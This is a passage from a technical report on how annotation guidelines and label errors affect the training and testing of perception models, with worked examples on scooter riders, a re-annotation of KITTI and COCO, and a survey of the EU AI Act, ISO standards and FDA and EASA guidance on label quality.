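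In the closest experiment, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for hate speech and offensive language under five versions of the same task, then trained BERT, a language model, on each set of labels. The models differed considerably in performance, predictions, and how quickly they improved with more data. However, the versions differed in how the task was structured, not in how the guideline defined hate speech.

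An older image study also came close to isolating the effect of instructions, but its relabelling changed more than the instructions. As Chan and colleagues describe it, Ma and colleagues (2022) relabelled two large photograph collections, Google Open Images and COCO, using descriptions of each object with positive and negative examples. They then trained five models on the old and new labels. With the new labels, results improved on Google Open Images, but only some measures improved on COCO.

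Recent work tends either not to train a model on the labels or to vary something other than the guidelines. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of a task. Median agreement was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa) when a version was repeated and 0.76 (Cohen's kappa) between versions, but the paper did not train any models on the labels. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* also varied the guidelines and measured only the labels.

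Other studies trained models on different sets of labels but kept the annotation rules the same. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) prepared four training sets of images from dirty car cameras, which differed in how precisely they were annotated. *Accurate weed detection in UAV grassland images via intelligent annotation* compared manual labels with labels that software proposed and people checked. Detectors trained on the two types of labels had almost the same mAP50, at 0.725 and 0.722.

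The surgical-instrument experiment by Rädsch and colleagues produced labels for the same 234 frames under three versions of the instructions, which is the first half of a direct test. Training several models on each set of labels would show whether the reduction in severe errors from adding pictures to the instructions carries over to the models. With so few frames, the result would be rough, and surgeons who had seen none of the three versions would have to label the test set. A similar test for driving would also need enough scooter riders in the test set to score them separately, since the overall average could hide the effect.

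## What inconsistent labels do to test results

A vague rule affects the test labels as well as the training labels, so a good model can fail the test or a bad one can pass it. A model can also score higher by copying the annotators' habits, including ones nobody intended.

### The same detections under three rules

Suppose a team tests two pedestrian detectors on a test set that shows 80 people walking and 20 riding scooters. Each detector finds 76 of the walkers and raises six false alarms on lamp posts. Detector A also boxes 18 of the scooter riders as pedestrians. Detector B, which was trained on labels that mostly left riders out, boxes only two. Their scores depend on whether the test labels count riders as pedestrians.

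| Rule for scooter riders | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders count as pedestrians | 94% | 94% | 93% | 78% |
| Riders get no label | 76% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Scoring ignores riders | 93% | 95% | 93% | 95% |

If the team requires at least 90% on both measures, only A passes when riders count as pedestrians, and only B passes when riders get no label. If the car has to brake for riders, A is the safer detector, but it fails when riders are unlabelled because its detections of them count as false positives. If riders are ignored in scoring, the two detectors look identical.

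A guideline that doesn't mention riders can lower a detector's measured precision even when the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a test set are riders, and annotators happen to label only ten of those riders. A detector that boxes all 100 people and nothing else gets a precision of 90%, because ten of its boxes have no label to match. A better model can't fix this, since nothing in the images shows which riders were labeled.

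### Re-annotating four public datasets

The re-annotation of KITTI described earlier was part of a larger project in which Penquitt and colleagues also relabelled images from Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC. They wanted to label every visible object and split the work into small tasks. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, including doubtful ones, and each added what the others had missed. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each point. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each object, and some doubtful objects received as many as 44 votes. Experts removed duplicate boxes.

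The project paid for 5,000 hours of annotation. That was not enough to redo everything, so the researchers relabelled only the 5,000 validation images in COCO. In the Cityscapes training images, they kept the original boxes and added missing objects.

| Dataset | Original objects | New objects | Change | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
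| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +9% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The last two columns come from experts who looked for missing objects in 500 or 600 images per dataset. The new labels are clearly more complete, but they also miss some objects. When experts reviewed the original boxes that had no counterpart in the new labels, they judged about 95% of those in Pascal VOC and 53% of those in Cityscapes to be real objects.

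The COCO figures are hard to reconcile. If the original labels had missed 13% of the objects, adding the missing ones would have increased the number of labels by about 15%, not 40%. The experts may not have counted every item in a pile, whereas the new labels often cover each one. The number of labelled carrots rose by 450% and the number of books by 177%, partly because COCO's original annotators could draw one box around a whole group. The number of missing objects therefore depends on whether items in a group are counted separately.

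### Why tuned detectors fell on KITTI

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels. They had tuned three of them on KITTI's original training labels. The other three, which were not tuned on those labels, are general detectors that detect the objects named in a text prompt. The table shows average precision out of 100, averaged over classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

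| Detector | Tuned on KITTI | Original labels | New labels | Large objects, original | Large objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 |
| YOLOv8 | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 | 77.5 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 65.3 | 26.7 | 67.2 | 40.0 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 67.5 |
| YOLO-World | no | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 44.4 |
| OWL-ViT | no | 9.3 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 27.1 |

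The researchers conclude that the tuned detectors overfitted and do not generalise well to the real task. This is a little harsh, because a detector that misses distant cars because its training labels left them out has learned to reproduce those labels. The retraining described earlier also showed that these detectors can find many of the extra objects.

Much of the difference between the two sets of labels comes from convention. KITTI's creators deliberately left objects in the "don't care" regions unlabelled, and 16,060 of the 22,710 missing objects (71%) lie there. Counting only large, clear objects reduces the missing objects from 57.4% to 2.4% of the original count, and also excluding the "don't care" regions reduces them to 1.0% (397 objects).

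KITTI's official scoring allows for this convention. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's rules, does not count a detection as a false alarm if it lies in a "don't care" region or is below the minimum height, which is 40 pixels at the easy level and 25 pixels at the other two.

Penquitt and colleagues used COCO's scoring method rather than KITTI's, and they do not say whether they ignored the "don't care" regions. They left out objects whose winning class had less than 80% of the votes, but they evidently counted small objects, since their appendix gives separate scores for them. They think the general detectors improved because boxes that had been false alarms now matched a label. If so, some of the improvement may come from detections that KITTI's rules would never have penalised.

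The tuned detectors also lost 27 to 36 points on large objects, so small objects and ignored regions cannot easily explain the whole fall. Strict IoU thresholds are not the main reason either, because RT-DETR still fell from 96.2 to 50.2 when an IoU of 0.5 was enough for a match.

Differences in box placement and class definitions may have contributed. Among large, clear objects outside the "don't care" regions, 2,112 overlapped an original box only partly, with an IoU of 0.5 or less, which is more than five times the number of missing objects. The average also gives all seven classes equal weight, including "person sitting", which grew from 40 labels to 229 in the test images. A tuned detector that labels most seated people as pedestrians would do badly on that class. Scores for each class would show how much this affects the average.

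The 2.4% figure leaves out everyone less than 40 pixels high, but these small objects still matter for safety. According to the earlier stopping-distance calculation, a fast car may have to detect people who appear that small in order to brake in time.

The share of faulty labels also depends on these choices. In the earlier study by Penquitt and colleagues, it was 18% for KITTI's pedestrians, but it rises to 49% if small objects, less certain votes and "don't care" regions are included.

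### Do model rankings stay the same?

A team that only wants to choose between models might not mind if every score is wrong by a similar amount. Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings stayed largely stable under the new labels. This is true of COCO and Pascal VOC, where only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places.

Rankings were much less stable on the driving datasets when the labels changed. Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. RT-DETR led Grounding DINO by 49 points on KITTI's original labels and trailed it by 12 on the new ones. Rankings tend to stay the same when a change in the labels affects all the models alike, but only half of these detectors had learned KITTI's old convention.

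Rankings can also change when models are close together. POPE tests whether models can tell if a given object appears in a photograph, using COCO's labels as the correct answers. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected those answers and found more errors among the "yes" answers than the "no" answers. The correction changed the ranking by F1 score considerably. Many of the models still got more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so small differences decided their order. If two models score 91% and 90% on 1,000 questions, ten answers separate them, and 20 wrong labels could easily reverse the result.

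Wrong labels can be especially common in test sets of hard cases. Suppose 3% of 1,000 image labels are wrong, and a model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled images. A hard test set built from the images where the model and the label disagree would contain about 49 model errors and up to 30 wrong labels. Nearly two-fifths of the set could then be mislabelled, and a better model would be marked wrong for classifying those images correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which scored 103 models, found that choosing images by a model's failures concentrates label errors in vision benchmarks.

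### Searching for label errors automatically

Teams can look for wrong labels by running a detector and reviewing the detections that match no label. On KITTI, this finds almost every error in the original labels, but reviewers would have to check about 56 detections for each real error. Teams therefore need to rank the detections so that reviewers see the most likely errors first.

Penquitt and colleagues used their new labels to compare four ways of doing this. The simplest ranks the unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether a detection is correct. ObjectLab combines the detector's confidence with a score for the quality of all the labels in the image. Loss inspection looks for large values of the error measure that the detector minimises during training. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for all label errors, followed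 by the score for errors on large, clear objects.

| Method | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| MetaDetect | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| ObjectLab | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Loss inspection | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.16 |

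Ranking by confidence beat the specialised methods on all four datasets when every error counted. For large, clear objects, MetaDetect did much better on KITTI and about equally well on the other three.

KITTI's labeling conventions probably explain this reversal. Most of its "errors" are in regions that its creators chose not to label, and a confident general detector finds many of the objects there. MetaDetect learns which detections are correct from the original labels, so it may learn to rate detections of the kind that KITTI leaves out as less likely to be correct. MetaDetect found only 16% of all the errors but 48% of those on large, clear objects.

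Loss inspection was at a disadvantage because it works only with certain detectors and had to use Cascade R-CNN, which was weaker on most of the datasets. When all the methods used Cascade R-CNN, the gaps between them were smaller and ObjectLab did best on COCO. The researchers also set each method's cut-off where its F1 score was highest, which a team could do only if it already knew the errors.

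For a safety-critical test set, the number of missed errors matters more than the F1 score. On KITTI, both MetaDetect and the confidence ranking missed about half of the errors on large, clear objects at these cut-offs. Penquitt and colleagues' earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians also missed errors. Its detectors proposed boxes for only 186 and 260 of 330 known errors, so no ranking of those boxes could have found the rest.

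Automatic search also cannot distinguish a labeling error from a labeling convention. A general detector finds scooter riders the guideline excludes as readily as those an annotator overlooked. Someone who knows what the labels are for still has to decide which riders to label.

Relabelling a test set from scratch may cost little compared with developing a car. Three rounds of marking, two rounds of drawing boxes and 11 votes per object would take about 160 hours for the 1,497 test images, based on the average times that Penquitt and colleagues report for KITTI. That comes to roughly €700 at the €4.50 an hour they paid a company in India. Extra votes on doubtful objects and the experts' time would add to this.

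### Does disagreement cap the score?

If people label the same image differently, even an excellent model will contradict some of the labels. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) argue that this sets an upper limit on measurable performance. They estimate the limit by scoring one annotator's boxes against another's, as if the first annotator were a detector. They give all the boxes the same confidence, swap the annotators' roles at random, and repeat the calculation on 1,000 samples, each containing a tenth of the images.

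| Dataset | Annotators scored against each other (95% interval) | Best model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LVIS, boxes | 62.6–67.5 | 66.8 |
| LVIS, outlines | 57.3–62.2 | 60.2 |
| TexBiG, boxes | 80.3–83.5 | 49.8 |
| VinDr-CXR, boxes | 44.1–50.1 | 31.4 |

The best model on LVIS was already near the top of the range, so they conclude that models have enough capacity for current object detection problems and that label quality holds them back. Models still had plenty of room to improve on TexBiG (historical documents) and VinDr-CXR (X-rays).

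Label errors do limit scores, but agreement between two annotators is not a true ceiling. Suppose two annotators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent errors. They will agree with each other on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect model will agree with each of them on 90%. The researchers themselves point out that a model can also exceed the supposed maximum if most annotators follow one reading of an ambiguous rule and the model learns that reading.

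The scoring also puts annotators at a disadvantage. If two annotators draw ten boxes each and eight match, the average precision is about 0.64, because all the boxes have the same confidence. A detector with the same ten boxes can score higher by giving its doubtful ones a lower confidence, which ranks them last.

The interval for LVIS may be too wide as well. It measures how much the score varies between samples of 500 images, although 5,000 images had two sets of labels. For the full 5,000, it would be roughly a third as wide, from about 64.3 to 65.9, and the best model would be above the limit.

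The limits for TexBiG and VinDr-CXR are even rougher. Many of their images have more than two annotators, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst calculated Krippendorff's alpha and converted it to an mAP with a straight-line formula fitted to other datasets, mAP = 0.836 × alpha + 0.197. For perfect agreement (alpha = 1), the formula gives an mAP of 1.033, above the maximum possible value of 1. They acknowledge that these limits may be less reliable.

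They also declined to set a limit for COCO. The only second set of labels they had for it followed a different guideline, and the two sets scored 28 against each other. Faults in the relabelled files may have lowered that figure, but labels made under two different guidelines can differ far more than labels made by two people following the same one.

In their 2026 paper on KαLOS, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst describe the limit more cautiously, as a stand-in for human performance that applies to data of similar quality. This reading is more useful, but a model that matches the annotators' score still may not match their judgement. Two annotators may disagree mostly about blurred shapes in the distance, while a model with the same score may miss a child beside the road.

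### What a test score can support

Missing labels limit how strong a safety claim can be. Suppose a test set includes 1,000 people near the car's path, annotators overlooked 20 of them, and a detector misses 10 of the 980 who have labels. The measured miss rate is 1.0%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1.0%, if the detector found all 20 unlabelled people, to 3.0%, if it missed them all. The true rate is more likely to be near 3.0% if the detector was trained on labels with the same gap. A manufacturer therefore cannot use this test to show that its detector misses fewer than 2% of people.

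Correcting the test labels can also inflate the model's score. Engineers tend to review the cases where the model and the labels differ, which mostly corrects label errors that lowered the score. They will find unlabelled people whom the detector boxed, but not those whom both the detector and the annotators missed. To find these, the team has to search a sample of images without regard to the model's output, including areas with no labels or detections.

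A claim such as "finds 99% of pedestrians" means little without the labeling rules used in the test. It might cover only people who are on foot, at least 25 pixels high, and outside ignored regions. The safety engineer has to check that these exclusions are acceptable in the situations where the car will rely on the detector.

Where the guideline is ambiguous, the team can score the detector under each reasonable interpretation, as in the table for Detectors A and B. If the detector passes under all of them, the ambiguity does not affect the claim. If it passes under only one, a safety engineer has to decide which interpretation suits the car.

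## Versioning the rules and proving label quality

Annotators have often labelled much of the data by the time a safety engineer settles what an ambiguous rule means. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues about having to add a new property to the labels and send finished batches back for correction.

Their paper is inconsistent about how well companies track such changes. It describes carmakers and suppliers as using traceable, version-controlled guidelines, but later lists a lack of version control as a cause of inconsistent requirements. Both may be true if companies differ, or if daily practice doesn't follow official policy.

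### Numbering the guideline

A team can number its guideline the way programmers number software. A change that could alter an existing label moves the guideline from version 1.0 to 2.0, while a smaller one, such as fixing a typo, moves it from 1.0 to 1.1. Rewording an ambiguous rule can also alter labels, because some annotators may have read the old wording differently. If the author is unsure, a few annotators can relabel 100 old items under the new wording to see whether their answers change.

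Each batch should record which version of the guidelines its annotators followed. Recording the version with every label is safer, because a corrected batch contains labels from two versions. Release dates don't reliably show which version an annotator used, since some annotators will work from memory or an old copy for days after a new version comes out.

The change log should explain each change well enough for a newcomer to find the affected labels. An entry might read:

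> Version 2.0 (9 March) labels scooter riders as pedestrians because the car must brake for them. Version 1.3 left them unlabelled. The safety engineer for emergency braking made the decision. The change may affect any image in batches 1 to 60 that shows a scooter rider, so the team needs to search the training images and check every test image.

The work a change causes depends on what the old labels recorded. If scooter riders already had their own class, software can rename the boxes in seconds. If they shared a class with cyclists, people have to look at every box in that class. If annotators left them unlabelled, as in this entry, the label files don't show where the riders are.

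### Relabel everything or search?

Suppose the project has 100 batches of 1,000 images each, and the rule changes after batch 60. One image in 50 shows exactly one scooter rider, and the rest show none. The 60 old batches contain 1,200 riders without labels, and the 40 new ones will contain 800 with labels.

Applying the new rule only from batch 61 would leave 60% of the riders unlabelled. A model that fit these labels perfectly would then miss every rider at a threshold of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a guideline that omitted scooter riders.

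Annotators could check all 60,000 old images for riders, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute per image. Alternatively, the team could run a detector with a low threshold and have annotators check only the images it flags. The project's own detector would be a poor choice, because it learned to ignore riders from labels made under version 1. A general detector that accepts text prompts, or one trained on the first batches labelled under version 2, would probably do better.

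Suppose the detector flags 5,000 images, including 1,080 of the 1,200 that show a rider. The table compares the options and gives the number of riders in all 100 batches.

| Option for the old batches | Hours of checking | Images lost | Riders with a label | Riders without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Discard them all | 0 | 60,000 | 800 | 0 |
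| Discard the flagged images | 0 | 5,000 | 800 | 120 (13%) |
| Check the flagged images | 83 | 0 | 1,880 | 120 (6%) |
| Check every image | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

These figures are correct only if annotators notice every rider in the images they check. If they overlook 5% of those riders, a full check leaves 60 riders unlabelled in the old batches, and the search leaves 174.

Annotators find a rider about every five minutes in the flagged images. Finding the remaining 120 in the other 55,000 images would take them 917 hours, or nearly eight hours per rider. The team might gain more by spending that time on new images from districts with many rental scooters.

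However, the riders that the search misses are not typical. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 are small or poorly lit, and the detector misses 100 of these. The new batches add another 200 such riders, all labelled, so 100 of the 500 (20%) have no label, compared with 6% of all riders. A model trained on these labels will perform worst on small or poorly lit riders, who are already the hardest to see.

The team can estimate how many riders the search missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged images. Checking 3,000 of them takes 50 hours. If annotators find seven riders in that sample, the estimate for all 55,000 unflagged images is about 130, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 260. A team that needs a more precise estimate has to check more images.

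### When filtering is enough

Discarding the flagged images takes no annotator time, but it removes more than half of the riders available for training. Discarding makes more sense when the class is common, or when people cannot tell from the images what the new label should be. The team can also mark the detector's boxes as areas to ignore, which keeps the rest of each image. Filtering is more precise if annotators recorded useful attributes from the start, such as whether a person's feet were hidden.

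No published study seems to compare relabelling with filtering after a rule change. A team with enough computing time can train one model on the relabelled data and another on the filtered data, then compare their performance on riders.

Every test image needs to be checked, because if the search misses a rider in a test image and the new model misses the same rider, nobody will count the error. Suppose one image in ten is for testing. Checking all 6,000 old test images takes 100 hours, checking the 4,500 flagged training images takes 75, and checking a random sample of 3,000 unflagged training images takes 50. The total is 225 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to check every image.

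The team then has to retrain the model and test it again. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, because the test labels have changed too. The team should score both the old model and the new one on the new test labels, and report rider scores separately. It should also check for side effects, such as the new model boxing parked scooters as pedestrians.

### What an assessor should be able to inspect

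Assessors who judge the labels were not there when people made the decisions, so they rely on the team's records, each of which has limits.

| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and change log | which rules applied to each batch | whether annotators followed them |
| Reasons for the rules | which hazard each rule addresses | whether the team thought of every hazard |
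| Annotator training | who learned which version, and how they did on test items | whether they still apply it months later, against a deadline |
| Agreement by class and condition | where annotators label consistently | whether the labels are right |
| Adjudicated cases | how experts settled disputes, and whether similar cases got similar answers | mistakes that nobody disputed |
| Known gaps | which errors the team has found, and its estimate of their size | gaps that nobody has looked for |

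*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how the reasons can connect a hazard to a label, using the example of a stop sign detector. The car has to stop in time, so the detector must find signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Hawkins translates this and two other safety requirements into a minimum mAP of 0.90. A labelling rule then requires every box to contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.

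The evidence that annotators followed the labelling rule is much weaker. They received training, and someone checked a random sample of boxes, but Hawkins gives no sample size, error rate or agreement score. The training stressed labelling partly hidden signs individually, but that does not show that annotators extended the boxes over the hidden parts. The rule is also ambiguous, because a box with twice the sign's area still contains the whole sign and therefore complies. The example is simplified, and a real project would presumably record more, but it shows that a precise requirement for a model can depend on a loose requirement for its labels.

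An assessor can test the records by picking 20 labels, including some from rare classes, and asking the team for the version, rule and reason behind each. The team in the scooter example should also be able to show where it recorded, as a known gap, that about 130 riders in the old training images (perhaps 50 to 260) may still have no label and that most are probably small or poorly lit. An assessor should be suspicious if the records for a large dataset list no known gaps.

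Hawkins recommends that people other than the model's developers create the data for its final verification. This helps prevent developers from choosing convenient test images, but independent annotators who follow the same faulty guideline will still repeat its mistakes.

### What laws and standards require

The main laws, standards and regulatory guidance for driving, medicine and aviation do not appear to set a minimum agreement score for labels, so each manufacturer has to choose and defend its own.

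| Text | Status | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | in force, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | yes, for high-risk systems, but not directly for cars or aircraft |
| ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality | parts published from 2024 | no |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | published in December 2024, due for revision | no |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled devices | draft published in January 2025 | no |
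| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposals on AI | first regulatory proposal published in November 2025 | no |

A standard that does not bind by law can still bind a supplier if a customer writes it into a contract.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 covers the data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labelling. These practices must also cover the assumptions about what the data represent and any gaps that prevent compliance. Given the system's purpose, the data must be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A summary on the same page omits that qualifier, but the summary has no legal force.

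The purpose of the labels matters when a rule is missing. Pneumothorax labels that do not separate treated from untreated patients may contain no annotator mistakes and still be incomplete for a tool meant to find patients in danger.

Developers must also prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including labelling procedures, the origin of the data, cleaning methods, the reasons for key design choices, relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and signed, dated test reports. The list does not mention agreement scores or guideline versions, so a short description of the labelling procedure might satisfy the wording even if an assessor could learn little about the labels from it.

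The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

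Annex I lists the laws on medical devices in Section A, so Article 10 will apply directly to AI devices that need an outside body's assessment. It lists the laws on road vehicles and civil aviation in Section B. The Act mostly does not apply directly to those products, but lawmakers intend to build corresponding requirements into each industry's rules. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the articles that amend those industries' laws have applied since 27 July 2026. They require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules, but they do not themselves specify how carmakers should label pedestrians.

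If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a medical AI system before August 2028, later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining on corrected labels would count as a significant change. If it did, manufacturers could have a reason to delay correcting their labels.

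### ISO/IEC 5259 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists six parts, which cover terminology, measures, management, processes, governance and visualisation. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that they use these standards alongside their own protocols.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) quotes the standard's definition of data quality, which is that the data "fulfill the organization's data requirements for a specific context". By this definition, labels that leave out scooter riders can be high quality if the organisation never asked for riders. Article 10 is stricter here because it ties completeness to the system's purpose.

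The part on measures does not settle which labels are right. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that most of the measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. If 970 of 1,000 values are accurate, the score is 0.97, but the standards often do not specify how to decide whether a value is accurate. They give this as the reason organisations hardly use the measures.

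Jung and colleagues wrote software that calculates 20 of the measures for data in tables. It can derive acceptable limits from a clean reference dataset or take them from an expert. In their tests, both the scores and model performance fell as they added errors. A similar tool for image labels would still depend on its reference data. If the reference labels followed a guideline with a missing rule, the tool would accept the same omission in other labels.

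Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), sets requirements for managing data quality but explicitly does not define detailed methods or metrics. Part 4 deals with labelling most directly. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has headings for labelling specifications, participants' roles, process control, quality checks and revising the results. European standards bodies adopted the published version unchanged in May 2025, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A developer who follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the EU has listed it in its Official Journal as supporting the Act.

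For road vehicles, the closest text is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026.

According to Hawkins, it requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance, and to analyse how faults in the data could violate a safety requirement. They must specify ways to prevent or limit those faults and be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. The lifecycle must also allow for changes in the safety requirements, such as the reclassification of scooter riders as pedestrians. None of the requirements Hawkins lists specifies how well annotators must agree. The mAP of 0.90 in the stop-sign example is Hawkins's own choice and applies to the model.

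### Medical and aviation regulators

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific about disagreement. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they established the reference labels. If the labels came from clinicians' readings, the description should include the protocol, how the manufacturer combined or adjudicated the readings, and how much the clinicians varied. The guidance does not set a limit on that variation. Even final FDA guidance is only advice, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because most AI-enabled devices need the agency's authorisation before sale.

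In aviation, EASA asked developers in a 2024 concept paper to ensure high-quality labels for supervised learning. Its November 2025 regulatory proposal builds on that work but is not binding. The European Parliament and Council have amended the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 10, into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components.
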